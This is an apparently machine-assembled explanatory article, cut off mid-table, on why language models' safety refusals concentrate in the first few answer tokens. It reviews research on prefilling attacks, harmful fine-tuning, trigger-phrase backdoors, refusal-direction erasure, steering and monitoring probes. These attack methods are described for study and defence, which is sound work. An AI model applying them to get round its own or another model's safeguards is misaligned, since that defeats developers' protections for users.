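# Which tokens of a language model's answer matter most for safety: evidence from training, steering, prefilling and monitoring

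## How an answer is built token by token, and what leverage means

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes its answers one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model produces each one based on all the text so far. AI companies train these models to refuse requests for dangerous help, and experiments suggest that much of this training acts on the first few tokens of the answer. A model that begins with "I cannot" usually goes on to refuse, but the same model will often help if its answer is made to start with "Sure, here is".

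The influence of early tokens on whether an answer is safe matters to anyone attacking, training or monitoring a model. It is less clear how generally this influence holds. Some models recover from a harmful start partway through an answer, and in models that reason at length before answering, the outcome may be settled much later.

### One token at a time

The word "learning" can be a single token, but more commonly it is two, "learn" and "-ing" (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). Llama 3, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. At every step, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the next position. This process is called autoregressive generation.

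If x stands for the prompt and y₁ to yₘ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a model gives "I" a probability of 0.98 as the first token, "cannot" 0.90 after "I", and "help" 0.60 after "I cannot". The chance that the answer starts "I cannot help" is then 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.60, or about 0.53.

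Each factor in the formula depends on all the tokens to its left. Changing the first token therefore changes the conditions for every later token, while changing the last one affects no others. This is a reason to suspect that the opening tokens, roughly the first one to ten, matter more than the rest, but the formula doesn't prove it. If a model were likely to refuse even after writing "Sure, here is", the opening would hardly matter.

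In practice, models tend to continue an answer the way they began it, which *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls autoregressive consistency. Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each paired with a prewritten refusal and a prewritten harmful answer, and measured the probability that two Llama models without safety training gave to each successive token. For both refusals and harmful answers, the probability rose steeply over the first few tokens and then levelled off. The models did not reach the near-certainty that the paper's formal definition requires. Lyu and colleagues interpret the data as support for a weaker version, since the same thing can usually be worded in many ways.

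A harmless example shows how much one token can affect the text that follows. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, studied three models that write a reasoning trace, the text a model writes to itself before its final answer. On school mathematics problems, the traces mostly began with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First", and those beginning with "Okay" or "Alright" were much longer. The difference remained when the researchers made the models start with each of the four words on the same problems, so it can't be explained just by harder problems leading models to start with "Okay".

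They then took traces that began with one of the words associated with longer reasoning, replaced only that word, kept the next 199 tokens, and let the model continue. In the smallest model, changing the first word to "To" cut the remaining reasoning from an average of 1,461 tokens to 419, while accuracy fell from 88.6% to 86.3%. The first word therefore still affected the output 200 tokens later.

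### From predicting text to refusing requests

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3. The result is a base model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the large Llama 3.1 base model with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida and fragments of what looks like web page data. Tülu 3, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

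Developers turn a base model into an assistant by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are answers for the model to imitate, and training raises the probability of each token in them. In preference training, people or other models pick the better of two answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind they picked. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate model to score answers as people would, then optimises the assistant against that score. Lambert stresses that supervised fine-tuning updates the model token by token, while preference training updates it at the level of whole responses.

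An aligned model is a base model that has gone through this process and learned both to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. A refusal here is an answer that declines the request, usually in stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "I apologize".

### How far training moved each position

To say where training changed a model, researchers compare its next-token probabilities before and after, at the same position and following the same text. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

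KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) × ln( P(v) / Q(v) )

P holds the aligned model's probabilities, Q the base model's, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. If the two models agree exactly, the result is zero. Here is an invented case with a vocabulary of three tokens, at the first position of an answer to a harmful request:

| First token | Base model (Q) | Aligned model (P) | P × ln(P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
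| "I" | 0.10 | 0.98 | 2.237 |
| "Sure" | 0.60 | 0.01 | −0.041 |
| "Here" | 0.30 | 0.01 | −0.034 |

The last column adds up to 2.16. If the base model's probabilities at a later position are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and training changes them to 0.62, 0.28 and 0.10, the divergence there is about 0.001. The divergence depends on the order of the two models, so exchanging P and Q at the first position gives 3.25.

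The measured divergence also depends on which model wrote the text. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* that the divergence between two models' whole answers equals the sum of the divergences at each position, averaged over text that the first model writes. When the first model is the aligned one, the kinds of answer it almost never writes add almost nothing to the total, even if training greatly changed its behaviour on them.

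Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* by measuring the divergence along harmful answers written in advance. In Llama 2 and Gemma, they found it concentrated in the first few tokens. They use the term "shallow alignment" for training that changes next-token probabilities mainly at the start of an answer.

### Steering and prefilling

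Finding out what a position does takes an experiment that interferes with it, not just a measurement of change. This field relies mostly on two methods.

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token as it makes a prediction. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) wrote pairs of multiple-choice prompts that differed only in the final answer letter, which matched either a behaviour such as flattery or its opposite. They averaged the difference in activations between the two prompts in each pair to get a steering vector, then added it, scaled up or down, at every position after the prompt. Adding the flattery vector made Llama 2 praise a user's plan to eat only dessert, while subtracting it made the model advise against the plan.

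Steering at every position cannot show which position mattered. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered only a short span starting at the last token of the prompt. The effect can outlast the steering, because any token it changes becomes part of the text the model uses to generate all later tokens.

A prefill is text placed at the start of the model's turn, which the model then continues as if it had written it. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* presented prefilling to developers as a way to skip preambles or force a data format. Attackers can also use it to start the model's answer with "Sure, here is". The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a given attack.

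Safety testers also use prefills to see whether a model will continue misconduct already under way. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text in three places: the reasoning trace, roughly the first 25 words of the answer, and a whole earlier turn of the conversation.

### A model with two branches

As a toy example, suppose every answer to a harmful request opens with either a refusal or compliance, and then either turns harmful or doesn't. The base model opens with compliance 90% of the time, matching the three-token table above. Two aligned models, one shallow and one deep, both do so only 2% of the time. They differ only in what follows a compliant opening.

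| Model | Opens with compliance | Harm after a refusal opening | Harm after a compliant opening | Harm overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 90% | 1% | 90% | 81.1% |
| Shallow | 2% | 1% | 90% | 2.8% |
| Deep | 2% | 1% | 5% | 1.1% |

For the shallow model, the total probability of a harmful answer is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.0278. Training that cuts the 90% to 5% produces the deep model, but lowers the total only to 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0108. In a test of 100 harmful requests per model, a tester should expect about three harmful answers from the shallow model and one from the deep model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling the models apart reliably would take roughly a thousand requests each. If a prefill forces the compliant opening, the attack success rate is 90% for the shallow model and 5% for the deep one, so a handful of requests is enough to tell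 them apart.

Measuring an opening's effect by forcing it assumes that the model responds exactly as it would if it had produced the opening itself. Some recent models can sometimes tell inserted text from their own, an ability known as prefill awareness, so this measurement may be misleading for them.

### Three questions about position

The claim that the first tokens matter most can mean that training changed the model most at those tokens, that intervening there changes the outcome most, or that someone reading the answer as it is generated can best detect the outcome there. People easily confuse these meanings, and the toy models show why they shouldn't.

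Training gives both aligned models a KL divergence of 2.16 from the base model at the opening. After a compliant opening, the shallow model's divergence is zero, while the deep model's is still 1.99. But the deep model writes compliant openings only 2% of the time, so by the averaging rule of Entesari and colleagues, this change adds only 0.04 to the divergence between whole answers. The deep model therefore looks shallow when measured on its own typical answers.

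Leverage here means how much the final outcome changes when someone intervenes at a given position, with the size of the intervention held equal. Switching the opening from refusal to compliance raises harm by 89 percentage points in the shallow model and by 4 in the deep one, although training changed the opening equally in both models. The same switch also raises harm by 89 points in the base model, which has had no training to refuse. An opening's leverage comes from how faithfully the model continues it, and safety training may leave that unchanged.

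A monitor is a separate check that reads a model's text or activations to detect unsafe output and flag or stop it. A monitor that read only the opening and flagged every compliant one would catch 65% of the shallow model's harmful answers and 9% of the deep model's, because the rest follow an opening that looks like a refusal. A monitor that reads to the end could catch nearly all of them, but only after the model has written the harmful text. So the start of the shallow model's answer is the best place to intervene, even though a monitor detects the most harm by reading to the end.

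Something similar happens in real models. In *REACT*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added a steering vector at a single early token of the reasoning trace, then let the model write the rest unaided. They counted how many of 273 harmful requests produced both safe reasoning and a safe answer.

Their work also shows why the intervention has to be the same size at every position. When they trained a separate vector for each position in an eight-billion-parameter model, the fourth token showed no gain. Applying the third token's vector at the fourth position, at the same strength, gave a gain of 45 percentage points, so the earlier failure was due to the vector, not the position. When they used that one vector and strength throughout, gains ranged from 27 to 55 points at the second to sixth tokens and fell to between 8 and 12 at the seventh to ninth.

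Zhang and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read one property from a model's activations, to predict whether the output would be unsafe. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.65 from the prompt alone, 0.71 at the third token and 0.75 at the fifth. The risk was easier to detect at the fifth token than at the third, but the same edit helped only a little more than half as much at the fifth.

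Nearly all of the edit's effect came from changing one word. In 94% of cases, the edit at the third token changed the next token from "I" to "the". Swapping that word by hand, without editing the activations, produced 49.6 points of the full edit's 50.7-point effect. Keeping the edit but forcing the original next token produced almost no effect.

The controlled comparison covers a single model, and an automatic judge scored the outputs. Qwen3-8B already responded safely to roughly four requests in five. Editing its first token raised that rate by only about six points, and editing the fifth lowered it by about five. The position with the most leverage also depended on where the model's own reasoning began. When Zhang and colleagues put neutral words such as "First," at the front of the reasoning, the strongest effect moved to the fourth token the model wrote after them.

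## Refusal training in Llama 2 and Gemma, measured token by token

Qi and colleagues compared two open chat models, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, with their base models to find out which token positions refusal training had changed. All the models had about seven billion parameters. The paper first appeared in June 2024, and the ICLR conference published it in 2025.

Its requests come from HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of misuse. GPT-4 scored each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. Answers that gave partial help counted as safe, so the percentages below are, if anything, too low.

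### Refusals with the same first words

The chat version of Llama 2 began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the requests, and Gemma's chat version began with "I am unable" on 96.7%. To measure the effect of such openings, Qi and colleagues put them at the start of a base model's answer and let the model write the rest. The table gives the share of harmful answers.

| Opening supplied | Base Llama 2 | Base Gemma |
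|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With a five-word refusal opening supplied, base Llama 2's rate of harmful answers fell to 2.1%, the same as that of Gemma's chat version with no opening supplied. Qi and colleagues attribute the drop to a pattern the base model learned from ordinary text, in which people who start by refusing a request seldom go on to fulfill it. Safety training could therefore take a shortcut by making a refusal opening likely and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

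The experiment shows that such a shortcut would work, but not that the models learned it in training. It also counts any harmless text as a success, even if a base model drifts off the subject instead of refusing. When answers began with "I cannot", neither chat model gave a harmful answer, while base Llama 2 did so in 16.4% of cases and base Gemma in 8.7%. Training therefore apparently also changed how the models continue after those two words.

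### Divergence along a harmful answer

To check whether the chat models had taken the shortcut, Qi and colleagues needed text in which the refusal had already failed. They had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests. At each position k, they gave both models of a pair the request x and the harmful answer up to that point, then computed

KL( aligned(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ base(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) )

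and averaged the result over the answers. At the first position the models have seen only the request, so the divergence compares their normal first words. From the second position on, the chat model is continuing an answer that it would almost never have started.

In both pairs, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Qi and colleagues describe this as a budget. Preference training usually penalises a model for moving too far from where it started, and these models seem to have used most of the permitted change on the first few tokens.

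"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" offers two reasons why refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers written by people, who wouldn't naturally write half a set of bomb-making instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model is scored on answers it generates itself. Once it begins nearly every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, training has almost no harmful openings to penalise.

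Qi and colleagues had no access to Meta's alignment data and training pipeline for Llama 2, so they could not check either reason against the training itself. But they found that adding the missing kind of example to the training data, a refusal after a harmful start, raised the divergence at later tokens.

### Supplying more of the harmful answer

If a chat model resembles its base model after the opening tokens of an answer, it should behave like the base model when those tokens are supplied for it. Qi and colleagues tested this by prefilling the first k tokens of each harmful answer and letting the chat model continue. The attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50% as k grew.

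For Llama 2, Qi and colleagues report that the rate was 42.1% with 5 tokens supplied, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. The first five tokens added about eight percentage points each on average, while the last twenty added less than one point in total.

The curve also levels off well short of 100%. With 40 tokens of a harmful answer supplied, 57% of the Llama 2 chat model's continuations received the top harmfulness score. The rest may include both late refusals and poor answers, which the scores don't distinguish. Base Llama 2 reached only 68.6% with nothing supplied, so the chat model seems to have lost most, though perhaps not all, of its protection by 40 tokens.

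### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Two papers from 2023 had already suggested that alignment in general changes a model less than it appears to. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities while learning to predict text, and that alignment only teaches it which of the formats it already knows to use with users. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to align a model. They collected 1,000 prompts and answers, varied in subject but uniform in style, and fine-tuning on these produced a strong assistant.

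In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had Llama 2's chat model answer 1,000 instructions, then checked how the base model ranked the token the chat model chose at each position. That token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Where the two models disagreed more strongly, the chat model often chose a word of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" or "sorry". The models mostly agreed on the tokens that carried the answer's facts.

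Lin and colleagues then tried to do without alignment training by giving base models a general instruction and three example answers in the style of an assistant. On their tests, these models could match or beat fine-tuned ones, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

Qi and colleagues say their findings support the hypothesis, but others consider it too vague to prove or disprove. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such experiments show only that superficial methods can achieve some degree of alignment, and don't establish how much of alignment is superficial.

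*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the dispute over this hypothesis to undefined words such as "knowledge". Critics, including Raghavendra and colleagues and Lambert, took the hypothesis to mean that performance should level off after very little further training, and showed that on many tasks it levels off only after a lot.

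Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace the vague terms with the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task, when the program can use the model. The hypothesis is then that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pre-trained model is available. They tested this on mathematics, translation and following instructions with the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3. A program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong results on some tasks, but getting the best out of a base model typically took megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, far shorter programs reached the same performance, so post-training had a substantial effect even if it added little knowledge.

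This version of the hypothesis is about the amount of information, not token position. A change of a few kilobytes could alter every word a model writes, and a very large change could affect only the first word. Evidence that alignment is superficial in this sense therefore doesn't show that refusal is a few tokens deep.

### What low divergence leaves open

Lin and colleagues also found that divergence fell at later token positions in the chat model's own answers to mostly ordinary instructions. The decline that Qi and colleagues found is therefore not limited to harmful text or to safety training.

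Part of the cause is probably the text itself, because fewer words can sensibly come next as an answer gets longer. Lyu and colleagues measured the probability that base models gave to the exact next token of a harmful answer, and found that it levelled off at around 0.5. Halfway through a list of instructions, two competent models will agree on many of the words, even if training has changed one of them in other ways.

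Averaging can also hide a real difference. Suppose an aligned model has a 10% chance of breaking off into a refusal at the start of each sentence, its base model has a 0.1% chance, and the two agree everywhere else. The divergence at the start of a sentence is 0.37. If sentences are 20 tokens long, the average per token is about 0.02, which would be hard to see on a graph with a tall peak at the opening. Yet the aligned model would break off within ten sentences 65% of the time. The prefilling curve makes such a hidden difference unlikely for Llama 2, because it is based on what the model went on to write.

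Divergence also has no direction, so it counts changes in punctuation as well as changes towards refusal. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked at which tokens base Llama 3 models still favoured more than the aligned models did. They found mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. There were more of these tokens in harmful contexts than in harmless ones, at about 45 against 30 in the first three positions and 35 against 25 from the fifteenth on.

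Bach and colleagues lowered the scores of these tokens while the model was writing, in proportion to how much more the base model favoured them. After a prefill of four harmful tokens, this cut the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 from 47.5% to 0.2%. Because the procedure amplifies the existing difference between the two models, some of the difference that remained after four harmful tokens probably favoured refusal but was too weak to change the outcome by itself. Garbled text would also count as a failed attack, though scores on most standard benchmarks barely changed.

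### Measurements on newer models

Models released after Llama 2 also use stock openings. *SDialog* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building and studying dialogue systems, reports first-token probabilities for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. The model gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 on harmful requests, while its most likely first token on harmless ones was "Here", at only 0.26. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) lists the ten tokens most closely tied to safety for each of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Both lists include "I", "fulfill" and "request".

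The fall in divergence also persists, at least in Llama. On HEx-PHI requests, Bach and colleagues measured a drop from about 1.8 at the start of Llama 3.1's answers to about 0.5 later on.

In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had the smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family answer 500 harmful requests. They then compared the model's next-token probabilities over those answers with and without an added prompt telling it to be safe. The divergence spiked within the first ten tokens and faded after the thirtieth. This shows which tokens a safety prompt affects, and they may not be the same tokens that safety training affects.

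Their data also suggest that divergence is high at early positions partly because words that commit a model to complying tend to come first. Divergence was especially high where the model wrote "Here", "Sure" or "Certainly", or formatting such as a title, and higher than the position of those tokens could explain.

Comparisons with a base model have also become harder to interpret. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) finds that Qwen3 base models already write somewhat like assistants, with numbered lists in 22–40% of their answers, compared with 1–10% for Llama 3 base models. If a base model already writes like an assistant before alignment training, low divergence from it may be a poor measure of how deep that training went.

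The pattern changes when models are trained to do something other than refuse immediately. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models to assess the user's intent and state a decision to comply or refuse before replying. The training had most of its effect on this short deliberation. Forcing the decision to "refuse" gave a safe reply every time, even before the training, so the stated decision had the same effect as "I cannot" in Llama 2.

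The clearest counterexample is *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety before they answer. The trained model's divergence from its base model stayed high throughout the reasoning and final answer on a set of safety examples, but very low on general examples. Predictable text therefore can't be the only reason divergence is low late in an answer, since a different kind of training keeps it high there. This result doesn't show whether all the extra divergence makes the model safer.

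Most of these measurements come from models with eight billion parameters or fewer. The method needs the full next-token probabilities of an aligned model and its base model, which outsiders don't have for the leading commercial systems. Qi and colleagues chose Llama 2 and Gemma because they considered these models' safety training the closest to that of commercial models, but they made that judgement in 2024.

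### Before the first output token

All of these measurements begin with the model's output. By then the model has already processed the request and may have detected that it is harmful.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked at activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because the chat format adds markers after the instruction. The revealing cases were those where the model wrongly accepted a harmful request or wrongly refused a harmless one.

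Zhao and colleagues found that the activations for a harmful request at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmful requests, even if the model went on to accept it. At the end of the prompt, the activations for accepted harmful requests resembled those for other requests that the model accepts. The activations therefore showed whether a request was harmful a few tokens before they showed whether the model would refuse it, and they showed both before the model had written anything. The markers added after the instruction seem to matter for refusal, because the model sometimes stopped refusing the same request when Zhao and colleagues removed the marker that closes the user's turn.

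*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that erasing one direction from a model's activations largely disables refusal. Zhao and colleagues later identified a second direction, for harmfulness. In Llama 2, the similarity between the two was about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so distinguishing them required another test.

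For that test, they followed the request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". The correct answer for a harmful request therefore sounded like agreement, which reversed the usual link between harm and refusal. Asked about baking a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". Asked about making a bomb, the model answered "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed this to "No". The refusal direction pushed the model towards words of refusal regardless of the right answer, while the harmfulness direction changed its assessment of the request.

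This evidence suggests that when a model refuses, it has largely decided to do so before its first word. The term "shallow alignment" describes where that decision appears in the text, but indicates little about how much processing lies behind it. Recognising that a request is harmful still doesn't reliably prevent a harmful answer after a compliant start. A prefill comes after both prompt positions, and more than half of Llama 2's answers turned harmful once enough of a harmful answer was in place.

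Models also seem to learn to recognise harm before refusal training. In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama and Pace extracted harmfulness directions from 39 training checkpoints of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Directions from about 100,000 steps into the first stage of pre-training could already shift the finished assistant's refusal rate predictably. Directions extracted after supervised fine-tuning worked much better. Adding a direction could push the refusal rate close to 100%, but subtracting it lowered the rate only modestly, so harmfulness is probably only one of the reasons the model refuses.

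They also found that a simple classifier could separate harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly even in a model with random weights, because the two sets used different words. Rewriting the test prompts in other vocabulary lowered some of the early scores from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing. The groupings that Zhao and colleagues found at the end of the instruction may also reflect vocabulary, since harmful requests share words whether or not the model accepts them. Their question about harm is stronger evidence, because changing the activations changed the model's answer.

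*HARC* (2026) also finds that the harmfulness and refusal directions are separable before generation starts, and reports that jailbreaks work by suppressing both at that stage. It proposes fine-tuning that ties harmfulness to refusal at positions in both the prompt and the answer.

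## Six gradient steps that undid refusal, and why training acts on the opening

If refusal depends mostly on how an answer opens, fine-tuning that changes the opening should be enough to remove it. Researchers already knew that fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples could undo a chat model's safety training. Qi and colleagues repeated this attack on the Llama 2 chat model and measured its effect at each token position.

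The fine-tuning data consisted of 100 harmful requests, each paired with an answer that complied. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in gradient steps. At each step, the software calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the example answers. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Six steps of 64 examples each went through the set a little less than four times.

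| Gradient steps | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 87.9% |

Fine-tuning for 25 passes through the same examples brought the rate to 88.9%, so the first six steps did nearly all the damage.

For the original chat model, the loss and the size of the gradient were much larger at the first few tokens of the harmful answers than at later ones. Qi and colleagues then had the fine-tuned models answer a separate set of harmful requests and compared their next-token probabilities with those of the original. The KL divergence between them was also largest at the opening.

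In these measurements, fine-tuning changed the model most at the opening of the answer. Later positions changed too, so the measurements don't show that the change at the opening caused the loss of refusal.

Fine-tuning on harmless data had a similar but milder effect. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model to summarise chats from the Samsum dataset and to turn questions into database queries. In both cases the gradient was again largest at the first few tokens. The chat model had learned to begin ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the new examples went straight to the answer.

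After ten steps, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.1% with the summaries and 13.6% with the queries. After more than 600 steps, the rates were only slightly higher, at 25.5% and 14.9%. Qi and colleagues suggest that large early updates to the model's usual openings also disrupt its refusal openings. In a separate comparison, gradually increasing the step size over the first ten steps kept the final rates below 4%. That fits their explanation, but smaller early steps reduce the change at every position, so the result doesn't show that changes to the opening were responsible.

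### Why unexpected words produce large gradients

The reason the gradient is larger at some tokens than others lies in how a model computes its probabilities. At each position it gives every token i in its vocabulary a score zᵢ, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the training example has token c at that position, the loss is the negative logarithm of that token's probability:

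L = −ln p_c = −z_c + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

To find the gradient, differentiate L with respect to each score. The first term gives −1 for token c and zero for every other token. The second gives exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is just pᵢ. Together:

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − 1 if i is the example's token, and pᵢ otherwise

The gradient for each token's score is the token's predicted probability minus its target, which is 1 for the token in the example and 0 for every other token. Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient.

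Suppose a harmful example begins with "Here", to which the chat model gives a probability of 0.02, while it gives "I" 0.95. Later in the same answer, the model gives the example's next token a probability of 0.95. These numbers are invented, but they show the size of the difference:

| | First token | Later token |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the example's token | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Loss | 3.91 | 0.05 |
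| Gradient for that token's score | −0.98 | −0.05 |
| Gradient for the other scores, added up | +0.98 | +0.05 |

The gradient for the example's token is almost 20 times as large at the first position. Of the 0.98 that falls on the other tokens there, 0.95 is on "I", the usual first word of a refusal. A single update therefore makes "Here" more likely and "I" less likely.

This formula doesn't include a token's position, so the hundredth token produces as large a gradient for the scores as an equally improbable first token. Harmful fine-tuning acts mainly on the opening because that is where the chat model gives a harmful answer's tokens the lowest probability. Once the answer is under way, the model predicts much of the rest fairly well.

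The formula covers only the scores, but the gradient for the parameters also depends on how strongly each parameter affects the scores, which could differ by position. Bach and colleagues use this difference to explain why training acts on the opening. In their account, later tokens depend on longer contexts, which dilutes the gradient, while parameters that affect early tokens also receive gradients from the loss on later ones.

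The falling divergence measured in Llama 3.1 fits both explanations. But Qi and colleagues raised the divergence at later tokens by training on refusals that followed a harmful start. That should have been difficult if distance from the start were the main obstacle. The formula predicts that such training would work, because a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer is very unexpected.

### The consistency theorem

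The same reasoning may explain why refusal training was shallow in the first place. In June 2026, Lyu and colleagues published a theorem about training a base model to refuse. The theorem assumes autoregressive consistency, which means that after some position t_c, the base model gives every next token of a training answer a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small.

The proof uses the fact that when one token is nearly certain, a small change in the scores hardly changes the probabilities. The squared derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the scores sum to less than 2ε. Lyu and colleagues assume that the scores change with the parameters at a rate of at most C. By the chain rule, the probabilities at late positions then change with the parameters at a rate below C√(2ε).

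Late tokens therefore add little to the gradient. In supervised fine-tuning, each contributes less than C√(2ε) / (1 − ε). The exact gradient derived above gives a tighter limit of √2 × Cε, or about 0.07C for a token with probability 0.95.

This covers only the first step, since training could gradually make the late tokens less certain. Lyu and colleagues therefore track how ε can grow:

εₖ₊₁ = εₖ + C√(2εₖ) × ηgₖ + (B/2) × η²gₖ²

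Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and gₖ is the length of the gradient at step k. B limits how sharply the probabilities can curve as the parameters change. If the learning rate is small enough for the number of steps, the late probabilities after training are within a chosen tolerance of the base model's. The result holds for supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

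The theorem limits change at late positions but assumes that training succeeds at the early ones. The limit also depends partly on the theorem's learning-rate condition, since any model changes little if the training is gentle enough. Near-certainty allows more training under that condition. With a tolerance of 0.1, the condition allows about 3.4 times as much total movement when ε starts at 0.01 as when it starts at 0.5.

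The second of those values is more realistic, since Lyu and colleagues measured an average probability of around 0.5 for later tokens. At 0.5, the gradient for the example's token is −0.5, about half of the −0.98 in the table above. The size of this gradient is 1 minus the probability, so its average is also around 0.5, even if the later tokens are a mixture of nearly certain words and open choices. An answer also has only one first token and often hundreds of later ones.

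Near-certainty therefore can't be the whole explanation. Late tokens may also matter less because their gradients partly cancel out. This would happen if most of the remaining uncertainty is between equivalent wordings, since different examples would use different phrases. Almost every refusal starts with the same few words, so the gradients at the opening add up. This would concentrate training on the opening even if later tokens weren't nearly certain, but the theorem doesn't cover this effect.

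The six-step attack starts from a chat model and trains it to comply, so applying the theorem to it requires also assuming that the chat model, once given a harmful opening, predicts the rest about as well as its base model does. The low divergence at later tokens suggests that this is roughly true of Llama 2. Harmful text inserted late in a refusal can also redirect what follows, so consistency matters beyond the start of an answer.

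### Holding the first five tokens in place

To test whether the change at the opening is what removes refusal, Qi and colleagues designed a loss that resists change there. For each token yₜ of a training answer, let rₜ be the probability that the model now gives it, divided by the probability that the original chat model gave it. The loss is

L = −Σₜ (2/βₜ) × ln σ(βₜ × ln rₜ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

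The number βₜ sets the strength of the constraint at position t. Differentiating the loss gives the ordinary gradient at each position, multiplied by a weight:

wₜ = 2 / (1 + rₜ^βₜ)

At the start of fine-tuning, rₜ is 1, so the weight is also 1 and training proceeds as usual. As the model makes a token more likely than it originally was, the weight falls, and a larger βₜ makes it fall faster.

Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second through fifth, and 0.1 for all later ones. Suppose training has raised a token's probability from 0.02 to 0.20, so r is 10. The weight is then 0.48 at the first token, 0.02 at the second through fifth, and 0.89 after that. Learning has almost stopped at the second through fifth tokens but continues nearly as before from the sixth on.

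Because the constraint has no effect at the first step, Qi and colleagues also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, a common practice called warm-up. They tested the method on three attacks and three ordinary tasks. One attack trained the model to adopt an obedient persona, and another trained it to give harmful answers only when a trigger phrase was present. The first three rows of the table show attack success rates, and the last three show scores on the ordinary tasks.

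| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2, ordinary loss | Llama 2, constrained | Gemma, ordinary loss | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Obedient persona | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Trigger phrase | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Chat summaries (Samsum) | 51.7% | 50.1% | 51.5% | 51.9% |
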